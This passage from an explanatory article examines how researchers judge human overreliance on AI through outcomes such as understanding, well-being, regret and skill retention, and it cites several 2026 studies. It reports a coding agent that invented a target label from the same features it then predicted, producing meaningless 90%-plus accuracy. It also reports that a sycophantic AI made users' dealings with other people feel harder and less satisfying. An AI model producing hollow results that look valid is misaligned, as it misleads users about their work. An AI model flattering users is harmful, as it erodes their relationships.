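The data only weakly support such a cutoff. Across all 40 developers, the correlation between offloading and understanding was −0.145, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a group this size. It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers excluded a cluster of people with moderate or high offloading scores who understood their code well, but removing people who don't fit a pattern always makes the pattern look stronger.

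Five of the 11 developers in the cluster said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build. One described "not wanting to limit themselves to one line of thinking" and discussing plans with the AI at length. In contrast, four of seven developers with high scores and poor understanding already knew how to do the task and had used AI out of habit or to save time. In interviews, members of this group said they sometimes hadn't known a feature was in their program, or had asked for a "typical" version and never checked what they got.

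So heavy users may keep their understanding if they use AI to learn. This explanation rests on a few survey answers and interviews with two people from each group, and six of the 11 didn't report using AI for unfamiliar features. It also makes a cutoff harder to apply, because a company would have to know why someone was using the AI before deciding whether a high score was a problem.

### Judging reliance by its results

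Researchers could use many outcomes in place of a correct answer, including understanding. Ibrahim and colleagues propose checking whether users achieved their goals, whether their well-being declined and what they did later. They suggest measuring results immediately for factual questions, but days or weeks later for advice and plans. To choose any of these outcomes, researchers have to judge what matters.

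| Outcome | How researchers could measure it | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | Ask users whether they got what they wanted | The user's goal is the right one to serve |
| Expert rating | Have specialists grade the finished work | Professional standards outrank the user's taste |
| Well-being | Survey mood, stress or loneliness | Feeling better matters more than, say, hearing an unwelcome truth |
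| Later behavior | Record what people do after the advice | Some choices are better than others |
| Retention of skill | Test people without AI weeks later | People should still be able to do the task alone |
| Regret | Ask later whether they would choose the same again | The later self is a better judge than the earlier one |

These judgments can conflict. A student who wants finished homework achieves that goal by copying it, while the teacher wants the student to learn. The user in the essay example started with only a vague goal and ended with a specific one, so a researcher must decide which goal to judge the essay against.

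Ibrahim and colleagues define appropriate reliance as relying on the AI and achieving the desired outcome. Overreliance is relying on the AI and not achieving that outcome. Underreliance is failing to achieve it without the AI when using the AI would have worked.

These definitions can be applied to a cover letter or a career decision, but the results depend heavily on luck. If 300 people apply for one job with excellent AI-written letters, 299 will be rejected and count as having overrelied. A rational benchmark is meant to avoid this error, but it requires assigning a payoff to every outcome. The definition of underreliance also requires knowing what would have happened with the AI's help, which a record of someone working without it can't show.

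Researchers can still measure the average effect on an outcome by randomly assigning people to use AI or not. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned some of its 625 participants to stop using AI assistants. Stopping reduced loneliness and increased social contact.

Some effects appear only outside the chat. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying over time. A user could have been happy with every conversation, so a rating at the end of each chat might have missed the harm.

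Later behavior is often more convincing evidence than opinions, but it can be just as hard to judge. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot, with another person or not at all. People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisor, but donation decisions did not differ between the three groups. The advice may have had no effect, or it may have raised some donations and lowered others. Even if donations had clearly changed, the researchers could not have called this overreliance or underreliance without first deciding how much people ought to give.

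Keeping a skill matters more for some tasks than for others. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing speed at mental arithmetic is less worrying, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. They are more concerned about writing, judgment and critical reasoning, partly because people need these abilities to notice when an AI is wrong. A test of lost skill needs a comparison group that didn't use AI, since people forget things without using AI too.

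An advantage of measuring regret is that people judge their choices by their own standards, which suits decisions such as whether to move to another city. But people can't regret a mistake they never discover, and they may regret a sensible choice that turned out badly. They may also feel no regret about a choice because the assistant changed what they wanted.

### When outcomes disagree

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, show how much the choice of outcome can matter. They gave 20 professionals 30 minutes to build a model with a coding agent that would predict which employees would leave a company. The data didn't include who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. When simply told to do the task, the agent tended to invent a label from facts about each employee and then predict it from the same facts, which made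 the resulting accuracy of 90% or more meaningless.

Two of the researchers graded each solution for completeness and validity, starting from scores suggested by a language model. They corrected 15 of the 160 suggested scores, mostly validity scores. The study also tested whether participants understood what they had built.

Participants who kept more control over the work understood it better (a correlation of 0.73) but completed less of it (−0.59). Those with high understanding finished 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for those with low understanding. Two designers handed in complete solutions but couldn't answer any of the questions about them, while a data scientist answered every question but finished only an eighth of the task.

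If completion is the standard, the designers relied on the agent appropriately and the data scientist underrelied, but if understanding is the standard, the designers overrelied. User satisfaction would have given a third ranking, because people who trusted AI more at the start were more satisfied and more confident in their results, although their work was no better. Expert ratings of validity were somewhat higher for participants with good understanding (62% against 51%), but the difference was not statistically significant, so the ratings don't show which standard is better.

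The conflict may be smaller in ordinary work. The company that used this task for hiring gave applicants several days, which might have been enough time to finish the work and understand it. With only 20 participants from one company, the correlations are also imprecise. But researchers who choose an outcome after seeing results like these could defend almost any conclusion, so they should choose the outcome and explain why it matters before collecting data.
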